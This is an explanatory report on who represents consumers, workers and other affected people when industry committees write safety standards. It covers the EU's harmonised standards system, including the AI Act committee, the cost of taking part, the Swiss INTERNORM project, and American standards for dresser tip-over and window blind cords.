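# Who represents the public when industry committees set AI safety standards

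## How private committees come to write public safety rules

A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements or test methods for a product, system or organisation. One standard may limit the gap between the bars of a cot, while another may set out how a firm should manage risks to its workers. Most standards are voluntary. Committees of experts, most of whom work for companies, write them under the rules of a private standards body. Legislators have long left the technical detail of safety law to these committees, which can make a voluntary standard nearly as binding as a legal rule. The same is happening with AI, where a European committee known as JTC 21 writes the standards that give detail to the EU's AI Act.

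The affected public are the people who bear a product's risks without making or selling it, including people who never use it. Very few of them will attend a committee meeting, so public-interest delegates go in their place and speak for consumers, workers, the environment or fundamental rights. What these delegates can do depends on the stage the standard has reached and whose procedure governs it.

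### From a request to a published standard

EU law on toy safety, for example, states in broad terms what a toy must achieve and leaves much of the testing detail to standards. This division of labour dates from 1985, when the member states' governments adopted the New Approach to product rules. Three private organisations write European standards: CEN, its electrical counterpart CENELEC, and ETSI for telecommunications. They work under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012).

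The European Commission starts the process with a request that sets the standard's content and a deadline. A European standard written in response fills in the detail of an EU law and is called a harmonised standard. Before issuing the request, the Commission must consult the Annex III organisations, four bodies that the EU funds to take part in standards work: SBS for small firms, ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment and ETUC for workers. Only the national standards bodies, which represent countries in European and international standards work, can vote to accept or refuse the request. A 2022 amendment also gave them the exclusive right to decide on new work items and on the adoption, revision and withdrawal of the finished standards.

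A working group under a technical committee drafts the standard. According to *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025), which ECOS prepared with the European standards bodies and the other three Annex III organisations, any of the four may join a CEN or CENELEC committee without applying. They are observers in the technical committee, but their experts have the same rights as other experts in the working group. A clause is easiest to change at this stage, because nobody has yet defended it in public.

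Working groups decide by consensus. In an annex on computing specifications, the European Parliament and Council define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", and add that it does not require unanimity. A single delegate might be able to hold up a clause, but that depends largely on how the group's chair interprets "important". The chair has to judge whether one consumer expert facing a dozen manufacturers counts as an important part of the interests concerned.

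Each national standards body also runs a mirror committee, which follows the European work and decides the country's position. A national consumer association or trade union with a seat on that committee can help decide how the country votes, which no Annex III organisation can do in Brussels. A peer review cited by ECOS found that 57% of Europe's national bodies permanently include representatives of small firms and civil society in their governing or advisory structures, while 27% have no measures to include them. But ECOS could not compile data on who sits on the national technical committees themselves.

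The draft toy standard then goes out to public enquiry. National bodies circulate it and gather comments from anyone with an interest, and the Annex III organisations can send in their own. These organisations can also submit a formal opinion for or against the text, at the enquiry or at the final vote, which is recorded but not counted as a vote. The committee accepts or rejects the comments, and the national bodies vote. If the text passes, they publish it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

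Finally, the Commission checks a harmonised standard against its own request and the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A member state or the European Parliament may object that the standard falls short of the law, in which case the Commission can withhold the reference, restrict it or withdraw it later. A consumer group has no right to object in this way, but it can persuade a government to do so, which may be the closest it can get to a veto.

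Many European standards originate at the international bodies ISO and IEC, where outsiders have a weaker position. ECOS reports that, as of June 2023, 34.4% of CEN's standards originated with ISO and 74.4% of CENELEC's with IEC. About 40% of the harmonised standards cited in support of EU law are identical or nearly identical to an international text. To take part directly at ISO or IEC, an Annex III organisation needs liaison status, which lets it attend, comment and propose text, but not vote. It must apply separately to each committee, and the committee's national members vote on the application, with no deadline. Some committees have turned down ECOS, ETUC and SBS. An organisation without liaison status can still comment through the parallel European enquiry, but it cannot attend the ISO or IEC meeting that decides what to do with the comment.

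### The legal weight of a harmonised standard

Once the reference appears in the Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that its product meets the matching legal requirements. Companies can prove compliance in other ways, but few have much reason to, because the standard is often the easiest and cheapest route, as the consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC point out in *For a 'Standardisation Governance Act'* (2024). So when a committee sets a limit value for a toy, it is, for most practical purposes, setting that limit for the market.

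In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt*, a contract dispute over crushed stone for building work, an Irish court asked the European Court of Justice whether it could interpret EN 13242, a harmonised standard for such stone. The Court's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber)* (2016) held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. But according to EU Law Radar's summary of the outcome, national law alone decides whether a standard supplies an implied term in a private sale.

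Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Pierluigi Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, thinks it opens the way for European judges to become more deeply involved in technical standards. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) takes the narrow view that "part of Union law" describes only the Court's power to answer questions from national courts. That view became harder to defend after the Court's next major decision on the subject.

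That case began in 2018, when two campaigning organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. The standards supported the toy safety directive and REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation (Verfassungsblog, 2024). The Commission refused on copyright grounds and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal, but the Court of Justice overturned it on 5 March 2024. IPPT's *Toy safety standards part of EU law* (2024) reports that the Court considered the standards part of EU law because of their legal effects, and therefore found that the rule of law and the principle of transparency create an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The judges thus derived a right of access from the standards' legal status, which goes further than the Court's power to interpret them.

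In *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024), CEN and CENELEC stressed that the judgment had left their copyright intact. Copyright matters to standards bodies, especially national ones, because they earn part of their income from selling the documents. The two rulings gave people a stronger claim to read the rules once they were written, but neither gave the affected public a say in drafting them.

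In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation that would repeal the present one (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) summarises the main points. Standards bodies would have stronger duties to ensure effective participation by civil society, small firms, academia and public authorities, and dedicated repositories would give free access to standards developed under EU law. The proposal also clarifies when the Commission may use "common specifications", its own technical rules. These are a regulatory fallback, meaning a public authority's power to impose its own rule if the committee's standard is late or too weak. The Commission also wants to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, which could leave thinly staffed organisations less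 time to comment. Parliament and the member states must still examine the text.

### The American route

In the United States, committee members vote on standards. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write standards, such as ASTM International and UL, but writes none itself. Under ANSI's rules, committees should be balanced. Each voting member belongs to an interest category, commonly producers, users or general interest, and no category should hold more than a third of the seats for a safety standard, or a majority for other standards. The committee has to consider and answer written objections, and a member who is still unhappy can appeal.

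A consumer delegate on an American committee can therefore vote, which ANEC cannot do at CEN. But the rule offers less protection than it appears to. It caps producers' seats without guaranteeing anyone else a voice, and a retailer or a large corporate customer can fill a user's seat. It also applies only to the voting committee, while much of the drafting happens in smaller task groups, among whoever has time to attend.

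The United States has no single equivalent to citation in the Official Journal, and standards gain legal force there in several ways. States and cities write them into building codes, and a 1995 act requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of their own unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees household goods, must rely on a voluntary standard rather than issue a rule if the standard would adequately reduce the risk and most firms are likely to comply. This gives manufacturers a good reason to have a voluntary standard and to make it only as strong as it must be to avoid a federal rule.

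Many computing standards come from unaccredited consortia, which are membership organisations that companies set up for a particular technology. Andrew Updegrove, a lawyer who helps to form consortia, writes in *Standards Stakeholders* (2006) that accredited bodies have to be broadly representative, but consortia don't, and they rarely feel obliged to include consumers. He said annual dues for the top membership tier were usually $10,000 to $50,000, and up to $1 million in the most ambitious consortia. Members in that tier typically get a seat on the board or a say in who sits on it, and the board decides which standards the consortium will work on.

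### Why companies fill the seats

Companies do most of the work partly because they know the most. The engineers who design a product know how it fails and what a test costs. Companies also have a stake in the result, since a badly drafted clause can force them to retool a factory. Updegrove adds less innocent motives. A firm may collect royalties if the standard requires its patented technology, gain a head start on rivals, or join to stall a standard that threatens its position. He cites a 2001 study of working groups at three international bodies in which 60% of participants came from product vendors or service providers.

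Money also limits who can take part. An employer that pays for an expert's hours and travel is making an investment, as ECOS observes, and recovers it through sales. A trade union or an environmental group sells nothing that the standard could make more profitable, so it can take part only if somebody funds it, however welcoming the committee chairs are.

Leaving the detail to such committees has advantages, which Davis and Schmidt describe for the AI Act in *Standardised bias?* (2025). Legislators can keep the law general and neutral between technologies, experts can fill in the specifics as the field develops, and companies can be more certain about what compliance requires. These arguments are strongest when the question really is technical and the buyer can judge the answer.

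Commercial incentives to protect people weaken when the risk falls on someone who is neither buyer nor seller. According to Updegrove, industry's self-interest in standard-setting is enlightened only to the extent that a standard's success depends on other parties choosing to adopt it. Customers can refuse a product they distrust, but a neighbour who breathes the fumes or a job applicant rejected by an employer's software has no such choice, so the committee has no commercial reason to win their support.

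Standards committees may also have to decide questions about rights. ANEC and BEUC complain that the draft AI Act told developers to examine their data for possible bias without defining bias, and required systems to be "sufficiently transparent" without saying how transparent that was. Under the European system, a standards committee would fill those gaps. The two organisations want the law to bar harmonised standards from defining ethical values or interpreting fundamental rights. They have a stake in this, since the same paper asks for more public funding and more rights for groups like themselves, but academic lawyers without that stake have raised a similar worry. Davis and Schmidt report that commentators see a dilemma for the standards bodies, which must either settle such questions alone, though they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so, or seek consensus among interests that may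 never agree. Davis and Schmidt also concede that it is easier to fault the legislators than to find a workable alternative within the framework the EU has chosen.

### What counts as influence

ANEC and BEUC distinguish access from effective participation, and say that committees often disregard civil society's views. Testing that claim requires a stricter definition of success than attendance. A delegate changes the outcome by getting a clause added, strengthened, weakened or blocked when that would not have happened otherwise. Speaking at every meeting is not enough, and neither is an accepted comment that only tidied the wording or asked for the same change as three national bodies.

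The written record is the best evidence of whether a public-interest delegate influenced a standard. Committees commonly log each comment with its author, the proposed wording and the decision, so a reader can compare the log with successive drafts to see whether the text changed. If only the public-interest delegate asked for a change and the next draft contains it, that is strong evidence of the delegate's influence, but never proof. A manufacturer may have conceded the point because a regulator was threatening to act. There is also no record when a delegate talks colleagues out of a bad idea before anyone writes it down. Many committees don't publish their logs.

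Voting records show who opposed a text and whether it failed, but a ballot usually covers a whole document, so the records reveal little about any one clause. In European work, the tally does not include the Annex III organisations. A failed vote after they have lodged a negative opinion is some evidence that the opinion had influence, and stronger evidence if the national bodies that voted no gave the same reasons.

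Interviews can reveal bargaining that the documents leave out. However, people misremember, and they tend to overstate their own influence. An interview deserves the most weight when what the speaker says goes against their own interest, as when an industry expert admits that the union's delegate forced a change.

Delegates' own accounts are the weakest evidence when nothing else supports them. Annex III organisations must report on their activities each year to the Commission, which funds them, and few grant holders tell a funder that their work had no effect. Reports of failure are a little more believable, although delegates may also write them to argue for a bigger budget.

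## Numbers, costs and the gap in resources

Counting the committees that public-interest delegates sit on is the simplest way to estimate the upper limit of their influence on standards, because a consumer group that never joined a committee can do little more than send in comments after others have written the text.

### Seats on national committees

Switzerland has the figures covering the longest period. In *Where Are You?*, Hauert examined the membership of Switzerland's mirror committees in 1987, 1997 and 2007 to learn whether consumer associations had become more involved as standards spread through the economy, and which subjects attracted them. *The INTERNORM Project* (Graz and Hauert, 2009) reports the main result, which is that consumer representatives took part in fewer than one committee in five in 2007, only slightly more than in 1987.

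Consumer delegates sat mostly on committees for consumer goods, and on a few with a broad subject such as corporate social responsibility. This is partly because consumer associations use standards themselves. Many of them publish magazines that compare products, and a fair comparison needs a reliable test method, so they benefit from joining the committees that set those methods. Hauert found evidence that associations which use standards in their own work take part more. Their magazines give them much less reason to follow standards for factory equipment, or for the software that employers use to assess job applicants, than standards for things people buy in shops.

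For the rest of Europe, CEN (2025) has some of the data that ECOS could not compile, because EU law obliges it to report on representation every year. It asks each of its 34 national members how many of their committees are relevant to consumers, to environmental groups and to "social stakeholders" such as trade unions, and on how many of those committees the group in question has a seat. Adding up the national answers gives these totals:

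| Group | Committees judged relevant | Committees where the group sits | Share of relevant committees | Share of all 11,111 committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 1,799 | 956 | 53% | 9% |
| Environment | 1,971 | 829 | 42% | 7% |
| Social | 1,866 | 1,438 | 77% | 13% |

The national bodies decide for themselves which committees are relevant to consumers, and some of the resulting coverage figures look respectable but are absurd. Poland's body counted a committee as relevant only if a consumer organisation already sat on it, so it reports 100% coverage with consumers on 8 of its 277 committees. Germany's also reports full coverage, with consumers on 204 of 3,724 committees. By contrast, Sweden's body judged about 200 of its 246 committees relevant, and consumers sit on roughly 30 of them.

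The Italian body reports social stakeholders on 288 committees but lists only 68 committees in total, so it has presumably counted two different kinds of group. Without Italy, the environmental share falls from 42% to 34%. The social figure needs even more care because Germany and Italy supply more than half of it, and the German count includes occupational health and safety bodies as well as trade unions.

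The last column of the table does not depend on these judgements but is skewed in the other direction, since it includes committees on subjects such as screw threads, where consumers have little need for a delegate. The true figure probably lies between the two columns. In Switzerland, consumers now sit on 42 of 169 committees, about a quarter. That would be a modest rise since 2007 if the two counts use the same method.

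Money explains some of the differences between countries in how many committees include consumers. Bulgaria's standards body considers 40 of its committees relevant to consumers, but consumers sit on none of them. It invited the country's best-known consumer organisation to join, but the organisation refused for lack of funds. Britain's standards body, BSI, reports that consumers sit on 222 of its 234 relevant committees, though this is partly based on estimates. Since 1951 it has run a network of consumer representatives, which now has 50 members, and the government pays their travel costs. If those 50 people covered all 222 committees, they would average more than four each.

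Consumer representatives who have a seat may also be unable to attend meetings. The Swiss body reports that its board included a member from a consumer organisation who was unable to attend the board's meetings.

At European level, CEN lists 215 committees, working groups and other bodies that ANEC could follow in 2025, compared with 236 for ECOS and 58 for ETUC. CEN says the organisations "had access and participated when relevant", which could cover both drafting clauses and merely receiving emails. The four Annex III organisations also sent CEN 57 formal opinions on draft standards that year, 15 of them unfavourable. Committees have to consider these opinions and respond, but the number of opinions doesn't show how many drafts changed.

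### What a seat costs

The EU pays for much of this work. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that its operating grants average about €1.37 million a year for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. These sums cover every subject the organisations deal with, from toys to AI. The Commission also said that EU funding for the Annex III organisations grew between 2015 and 2023 and mostly offsets their costs.

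ANEC (2025), by contrast, says its EU funding was about €400,000 lower in 2025 than in 2007, after inflation, while the range of its work has grown. Both accounts can be true, since they start from different years and the Commission's covers all four organisations together. ANEC has raised another €1.4 million from other sources since 2017, and national consumer organisations lend it their experts. The claim that grants offset costs leaves out the work an organisation could not afford to do. An organisation with a fixed budget stops taking on work when the money runs out, so its costs look covered however many committees it has had to skip.

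No reliable total for company spending seems to exist. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) reports a lack of solid data on what businesses and civil society groups spend. It describes the cost of sending experts as significant but gives no figure. Updegrove's highest figure for one company's consortium dues, $1 million a year in 2006, is roughly what ECOS now receives for all its work.

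The table works through one example, in which a consumer association sends one employee to one international working group through its national standards body. Two studies inform the estimate of hours. *Who influences standardisation processes?* (Ingvarson, 2025) describes an ISO group on risk management that held 38 online meetings of about an hour and a half each in a little under three years. In *Civil society organisations participating in ISO TC 228 and ISO TC 229*, Hauert, Audétat and colleagues report that their team received more than 900 emails about two ISO committees in two years, or about 225 per committee per year. Over half had attachments. The other figures in the table are assumptions, including a labour cost of €60 an hour with overheads and a working day of eight hours.

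| Item | Assumption for one year | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online meetings | 13 meetings of 1.5 hours | 20 | €1,200 |
| Meetings in person | Two meetings of three days, plus a day of travelling for each | 64 | €3,840 |
| Email | 225 messages at eight minutes each | 30 | €1,800 |
| Drafts and comments | Ten days of reading and writing | 80 | €4,800 |
| Work at home | Five days for the national mirror committee and for consulting the association's members | 40 | €2,400 |
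| Fares and hotels | Two trips at €1,200 | – | €2,400 |
| Membership fee | One national standards body | – | €1,000 |
| **Total** | | **234** | **€17,440** |

Most of the cost is for the 234 hours of work, or about 29 working days. A volunteer would reduce the cash cost to €3,400 but would have to give up those 29 days. An outside specialist at €120 an hour would raise the total above €31,000. Graz and Hauert put the average time to develop an ISO standard at 36 months, so taking part in one standard's development from start to finish would cost the association roughly €52,000.

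At €17,440 a seat, and with nothing spent on offices, coordination or policy work, ANEC's average grant would pay for about 79 seats, while CEN lists 215 bodies for it. ECOS's grant would pay for about 48 seats, with 236 bodies listed, and ETUC's for about 21, with 58 listed. The comparison is crude, because many of these bodies are presumably less active than the one in the example, and borrowed experts cost ANEC little. Even so, it seems unlikely that three organisations of this size could give most of their listed bodies close to full attention.

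A company that sends one expert on the same terms also pays €17,440, a trivial sum for a large manufacturer. The gap in resources arises because there are many companies. If a dozen join the working group, together they spend about €209,000 a year, more than half of ETUC's average grant for all its standards work.

### When a university paid the bill

A lack of money, time and expertise is the usual explanation for why civil society groups are missing from standards committees. The University of Lausanne came close to testing this explanation from 2010 to 2014, when it funded INTERNORM, a project that gave Swiss civil society groups a research team to do the groundwork, access to specialists and help with the costs of taking part in ISO committees. Graz and Hauert (2019) give the final account in *Translating Technical Diplomacy*. They led the project and had no similar committees to compare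 it with, so the successes they report deserve some caution and are probably less reliable than the failures.

The team invited about twenty associations. Those that joined included the largest Swiss consumers' association, three environmental associations, two trade unions and an association for people with disabilities. Only one partner had worked on standards before. INTERNORM joined the Swiss standards body as a single member at a reduced fee. The partners had originally planned to join five ISO committees but chose two, one on tourism services and one on nanotechnologies.

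Much of the work took place before anyone attended a meeting. ISO had 214 active committees in 2010 and more than 3,880 projects under way, and the team had to find the few that mattered to its partners and were still at an early stage. The nanotechnology committee alone had circulated more than a thousand working papers. The researchers summarized this material in one-page factsheets and explained the procedure in plain terms. They also brought in specialists when needed, including a toxicologist who worked on occupational health and the head of a Swiss label for sustainable tourism. The partners then discussed the drafts with the specialists and agreed on comments. By the end, INTERNORM had taken part in 11 expert groups, spent more than 45 days in ISO meetings and submitted more than 150 comments and drafting proposals.

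Some of those comments changed the text. Hauert and colleagues report that the tourism committee added a section on handling complaints. In nanotechnology, the committee adopted a change that the partners and the toxicologist proposed to a table of cut-off values. These values determine when a manufacturer has to produce a safety data sheet, which warns workers about a substance's hazards. The nanotechnology committee also accepted most of INTERNORM's comments on managing the risks of nanomaterials, and the tourism committee accepted most of those on protected natural areas. Other delegates may have wanted some of these changes too, but adding a section and changing cut-off values are substantive revisions.

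The committees accepted comments that came with replacement text and rejected general remarks. Delegates had to be in the room to learn why a comment was rejected, because the written feedback was often a single word such as "accepted", "noted" or "refused". Drafting replacement text is a skill that money can buy, and INTERNORM's partners seem to have acquired it fairly quickly.

On other matters, good drafting made no difference because earlier decisions had settled the question before the delegates arrived. Swiss and European consumer associations objected to a definition of nanomaterials that depended on whether the producer had intended to make them, since the producer's intention makes no difference to the person exposed. The committee refused to change the definition because its earlier documents already included intention. Consumer associations also wanted to merge three standards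 on adventure tourism, covering safety management, the competence of leaders and information for clients, because each is of little use without the others. ISO's Technical Management Board turned them down, partly because the working groups' mandate was to write separate documents.

The hotel industry resisted more openly. It had its own labels and classification schemes and did not want an international standard to compete with them. A working group had planned requirements for environmentally friendly accommodation, but after the industry obstructed the work, the group produced only guidelines. One industry representative called this a "damage limitation strategy".

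The hotels had deliberately left the Swiss tourism committee idle so that they could coordinate at European level. As a result, INTERNORM was the only voting member of the Swiss mirror committee in one ballot, and its vote became Switzerland's vote at ISO. In that ballot, a few associations with a university grant had the same formal weight as any other country's whole industry. They had it because companies had stayed away, and those companies could have returned whenever they thought the vote was worth the trouble.

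Several groups never took up the offer. Some worked only locally or regionally and saw no link between their work and an international committee. An umbrella organisation for patients, which mostly advises its members, could not fit standards work into its objectives. One association refused at first, then joined because one of its members happened to deal with standards in another job.

Even the groups that took part kept asking what they stood to gain. Their presence helped to make the result look like a consensus, whether or not they had changed a word of it. Because a committee agrees its text collectively and keeps its papers confidential, they could hardly go back to their members and claim credit for an improvement. They also could not be sure that companies would follow the finished standard, whereas the standards body would certainly sell it. When the Swiss body asked INTERNORM to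 lead its tourism committee, the partners discussed the offer but declined it for fear that others would use them. That was a reasonable worry for groups that preferred binding law to voluntary standards, though from the outside the refusal looks like a missed chance to set an agenda.

The funding allowed the groups to take part and win a number of real changes. They achieved much less where a well-organised industry had a stake in the outcome or where an earlier decision had already settled the question.

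### Timing, skill and the chair

Consumer groups may also arrive too late to influence the most important decisions. In the early 1990s a researcher interviewed about 30 people from consumer organisations, government agencies and industry about European toy safety rules, and published the results in 1995. Consumers had little influence while officials drafted the toy directive and negotiated the Commission's request to the standards bodies. Their input to the committees that wrote the standards was crucial because it was their best remaining opportunity.

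The toy study also found that European and national consumer representatives were not equally successful, so the effect of a budget for consumer representation could depend on which of the two it funds. The research predates the rule that the Commission must consult the Annex III organisations before it issues a request, so the early stage may be more open to them now. The study also covers a single product and rests mainly on interviews.

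Among the delegates who attend meetings, a few do most of the talking. Ingvarson, a researcher at Lund University, joined international, European and Swedish committees as an ordinary expert, told the other members about the research, and took notes over some 300 hours between 2020 and 2023. For the ISO risk-management group in the worked example, Ingvarson counted how often each participant spoke or wrote in the meeting chat. The count covered 49 participants from 15 countries, excluding the convenor and the secretary. The ten most active made 72% of the 1,784 contributions, and the top five made 46%.

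Fluent English speakers were about three-quarters of the group and made 91% of the contributions, an average of 2.4 per meeting against 1.0 for the others. The difference was statistically significant, although Ingvarson judged each person's fluency by ear. Men spoke slightly more than women on average, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

Ingvarson's notes show more than the counts do about how people got their way. Experienced members could use their knowledge of procedure against newcomers. For instance, they could close a discussion by claiming that another committee had already dealt with the topic, even when that was not entirely true. Members also paid more attention to opinions they heard in a meeting than to those sent in writing, which puts an organisation that follows 200 groups mostly by email at a disadvantage.

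Chairs had a great deal of influence because they decided what the group discussed and when discussion ended. They varied widely in how well they drew out quiet members, and some opened a topic by declaring their own position. A public-interest delegate who wins over the chair, or becomes the chair, might therefore achieve more than several who only attend.

Ingvarson could not confirm what kind of organisation each participant came from, so the counts do not show whether consumer or union delegates spoke less than company experts. The findings are also limited because all the meetings took place online and concerned risk management, which attracts less commercial rivalry than most product standards. They still favour concentrating on one group. A delegate who attends every meeting of one group, prepares text between meetings and learns the rules has a fair chance of joining the ten who do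 most of the talking, while someone who divides the same hours among five groups probably has very little chance in any of them.

In its 2025 evaluation of the Standardisation Regulation, the European Commission found that the regulation had been "moderately effective" in increasing the participation of small firms and civil society, but that many considered their real impact limited. These groups often lacked the resources, capacity and skills for long and complicated procedures. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission also mentioned how standards bodies govern themselves, and said that the Annex III organisations believe patchy participation at national level reduces their impact in Brussels. That seems plausible, since only the national bodies can vote.

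The Annex III organisations do not always see their participation as effective, according to a passage from the full evaluation that ANEC quotes with approval. The organisations would like a larger budget, but the Commission, which provides much of their funding, had little to gain from publishing the finding.

ANEC also says that even with dedicated outside funding, it struggles to engage as effectively as multinationals in JTC 21, the standards committee for the AI Act. It wants steadier funding and a change to the regulation, which requires standards bodies to encourage and facilitate participation. ANEC would like the regulation to take account of the actual results of consensus-building as well.

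## Consumers: American standards for dressers and window blind cords

Parents whose children died in accidents at home have spent years working on two American standards, one for dressers, which can tip over onto children, and one for window blinds, whose cords can strangle them. These parents and their allies in consumer groups had far less money than the manufacturers they negotiated with. But they could turn to a regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which can write its own rule if the voluntary standard is too weak.

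The CPSC must still defer to a voluntary standard that works and that most firms follow. Before issuing its own rule, it must find that the benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs and that the rule is the least burdensome way to deal with the risk, as Judge Pan (2023) explains in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*. Manufacturers can then challenge the rule in court. The CPSC can also enforce a part of a voluntary standard that it considers adequate by listing products that fail to meet that part as hazardous.

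### Dressers that tip over

A small child can pull a dresser over by opening several drawers and climbing on them. By 2022 the CPSC knew of about 200 children killed by falling dressers since 2000. Brett Horn, whose two-year-old son was one of them, told Swift (2025), an editor at ASTM's magazine, that dressers were injuring thousands more every year.

ASTM first adopted its stability standard, F2057, in 2000. According to Furniture World's *ASTM Publishes Revised Furniture Tip-Over Standard*, testers opened one drawer at a time and put 50 pounds, roughly the weight of a small child, on the front of it. If the dresser tipped, it failed. Furniture World's *Changes Proposed for Furniture Stability Standard in 2019* (2018) explains that the standard exempted units under 30 inches tall because the committee wanted to exclude nightstands.

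The subcommittee responsible for the dresser standard had about 130 voting members. Bill Perdue, who chaired it for a time, was a vice president of the American Home Furnishings Alliance (AHFA), the furniture makers' trade association. At an AHFA symposium, a CPSC official named Robinson called the standard "insufficient", according to Furniture World's *AHFA Sponsors Symposium On Tip-Over Accidents*. Kids In Danger, a child safety group, complained in its report *Furniture Stability* that many dressers failed even the standard's test, which had hardly changed in more than a decade.

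Consumer Reports, which tests products for the public, provided evidence that manufacturers could make more stable dressers. Of the 24 dressers it tested, 13, at various prices, passed its toughest test. Don Huber, its director of product safety, then asked the subcommittee to raise the test weight to 60 pounds and to cover dressers of any height. Furniture World's *AHFA Opposes Changes to Stability Standard Proposed by Consumer Reports* reports that the subcommittee rejected the heavier weight and postponed a decision on height. Approval would only have sent the proposals to a ballot of ASTM's full committee on consumer products.

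The parents and consumer groups then got one of the two changes. They wrote to ask AHFA to support covering shorter dressers, and the CPSC's acting chair, Ann Marie Buerkle, publicly backed both a heavier weight and a lower height limit, according to Consumer Reports' *Furniture manufacturers, government must act now to stop tip-overs, recall dangerous dressers*. In June 2019, ASTM members lowered the limit from 30 inches to 27 (ASTM International, 2019). But ballots to raise the weight to 60 pounds and to protect children up to 72 months old had drawn many negative votes that spring, according to the log of CPSC's *F15.42 Clothing Storage Units Fall Subcommittee meeting* (2019). The regulator also wanted the lower height limit, so the advocates can't take all the credit for it.

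ASTM's voting procedure made the test hard to change because members have to address every negative vote. A CPSC meeting log (2020) records one member's objection to new guidance on where to place the test fixture. A subcommittee motion to dismiss the objection as unpersuasive failed, and the guidance went back to a task group. A consumer delegate can use this procedure to stop a standard from getting weaker, but at the time it mostly helped those who wanted to keep the test as it was.

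Meanwhile, the parents were also lobbying Congress for the STURDY Act, which would require a stronger mandatory standard. The House of Representatives passed the bill in 2019, but the Senate never voted on it. Some companies came to support the bill, and in 2021 Consumer Reports noted the backing of Ikea and Williams Sonoma, which owns the furniture chain Pottery Barn. Ikea had reason to want a clear rule. It had recalled 29 million chests and dressers in the United States in 2016, and in 2020 it agreed to pay $46 million to the parents of a boy killed by one of them. Recalls and lawsuits may have weakened the industry's opposition, although the 60-pound test failed in the 2019 ballot.

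Two events in late 2022 changed the bargaining. On 25 November the CPSC published its own dresser rule, due to take effect the following May. On 29 December the president signed the STURDY Act. According to the CPSC's *Safety Standard for Clothing Storage Units* (2023), the act gave ASTM or a similar body 60 days to publish a standard that met a list of conditions. Its tests had to simulate children weighing up to 60 pounds and account for carpet, full drawers, several open drawers and the force of a moving child. If the CPSC found that the standard met the conditions, it had to make the standard mandatory in place of its own rule. Otherwise, it had to write a new rule within a year of the act.

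ASTM approved its revision 34 days after the act became law. It changed the requirements as follows:

| | Old standard | ASTM F2057-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on an open drawer | 50 pounds | 60 pounds |
| Drawers open during the weight test | One at a time | All, with any doors open too |
| Carpet | Not simulated | A 0.43-inch block tilts the unit forward |
| Clothes in the drawers | Not simulated | A separate test with 8.5 pounds per cubic foot |
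| Child pulling on the unit | Not simulated | A separate test with a 10-pound horizontal pull |
| Height covered | 30 inches and above, then 27 from 2019 | 27 inches and above |

The day after ASTM published the standard, Parents Against Tip-overs and AHFA asked the CPSC in a joint letter to consider making it mandatory. Kids In Danger, Consumer Reports and a retailers' association also supported it. The CPSC agreed in April 2023 by three votes to one, and stayed its own rule before it could take effect.

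The dissenting commissioner, Richard Trumka, argued in a statement on the CPSC website that the ASTM tests would leave children at greater risk. A still weight on the edge of a drawer puts much less force on a dresser than a climbing child does, and climbing is one of the most common causes of these accidents. Trumka also objected that children can pull harder than the 10 pounds of force used in the test. The CPSC's staff had cited a study in which children aged two to five pulled with 6 to 26 pounds of force. The staff had voted against an ASTM ballot in June 2022.

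So the parents backed a standard that was probably weaker than the one the regulator had already written. Parents Against Tip-overs told the CPSC that the problem had "gone unresolved for far too long", but speed alone does not explain the choice, since the CPSC's rule would have taken effect in May 2023 and the ASTM standard became mandatory only in September. In January 2023, a month before the joint letter, a court had suspended the CPSC's rule on window blinds after manufacturers challenged it. The parents may have feared the same would happen to the dresser rule, whereas manufacturers were unlikely to sue over a standard they had helped to write.

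The parents caused the change mainly by persuading Congress and the CPSC. The subcommittee had heard the case for 60 pounds years earlier, with supporting test results, and turned it down, although the deaths were already well known. By 2023, Congress required the heavier weight and the industry faced a CPSC rule if ASTM failed to act. The manufacturers then needed an agreement, and the parents' seats on the subcommittee let them help write the tests. Horn describes the standard as a compromise that consumers, manufacturers and retailers reached through hard work and "some conflict". AHFA says that it worked closely with the parents, both to get the act through Congress and to make the standard mandatory. Both accounts are plausible for this final stage.

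The standard remains mandatory for dressers made after 1 September 2023, according to the CPSC's *Clothing Storage Units*. It exempts units that weigh less than 30 pounds or hold less than 3.2 cubic feet. From the end of 2027 the CPSC may add requirements if children need more protection, which could reopen the argument about climbing.

### Window blind cords

A child who gets a blind cord around the neck can lose consciousness within 15 seconds and die within two or three minutes, usually without making a sound. The CPSC's *Safety Standard for Operating Cords on Custom Window Coverings* (2022) counts 209 strangulations and near misses among children aged eight and under from 2009 to 2021, 100 of them fatal. Some survivors have permanent brain damage or paralysis. These are minimum figures, because the CPSC relies on sources such as news reports, death certificates and hospital records and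 does not hear of every case.

The Window Covering Manufacturers Association (WCMA) is both the trade association for companies that make blinds and the accredited standards body that publishes the safety standard for them, ANSI/WCMA A100.1. Consumer groups therefore had to work within a process run by the industry. WCMA's *Comments on CPSC-2013-0028* (2022) lists every version of the standard up to 2018, and the table adds the next one.

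| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Removed loops from the ends of pull cords on horizontal blinds and some shades; required warnings |
| 2002 | Extended the rules on looped pull cords; added stops to limit the movement of inner cords |
| 2007 | Required a device to hold continuous loops taut |
| 2009 | Added limits for Roman shades, whose cords run behind the fabric |
| 2010 | Replaced detailed design rules with performance tests |
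| 2012 | Covered all products with inner cords and expanded the tests |
| 2018 | Removed long accessible cords from stock products, but not from custom ones |
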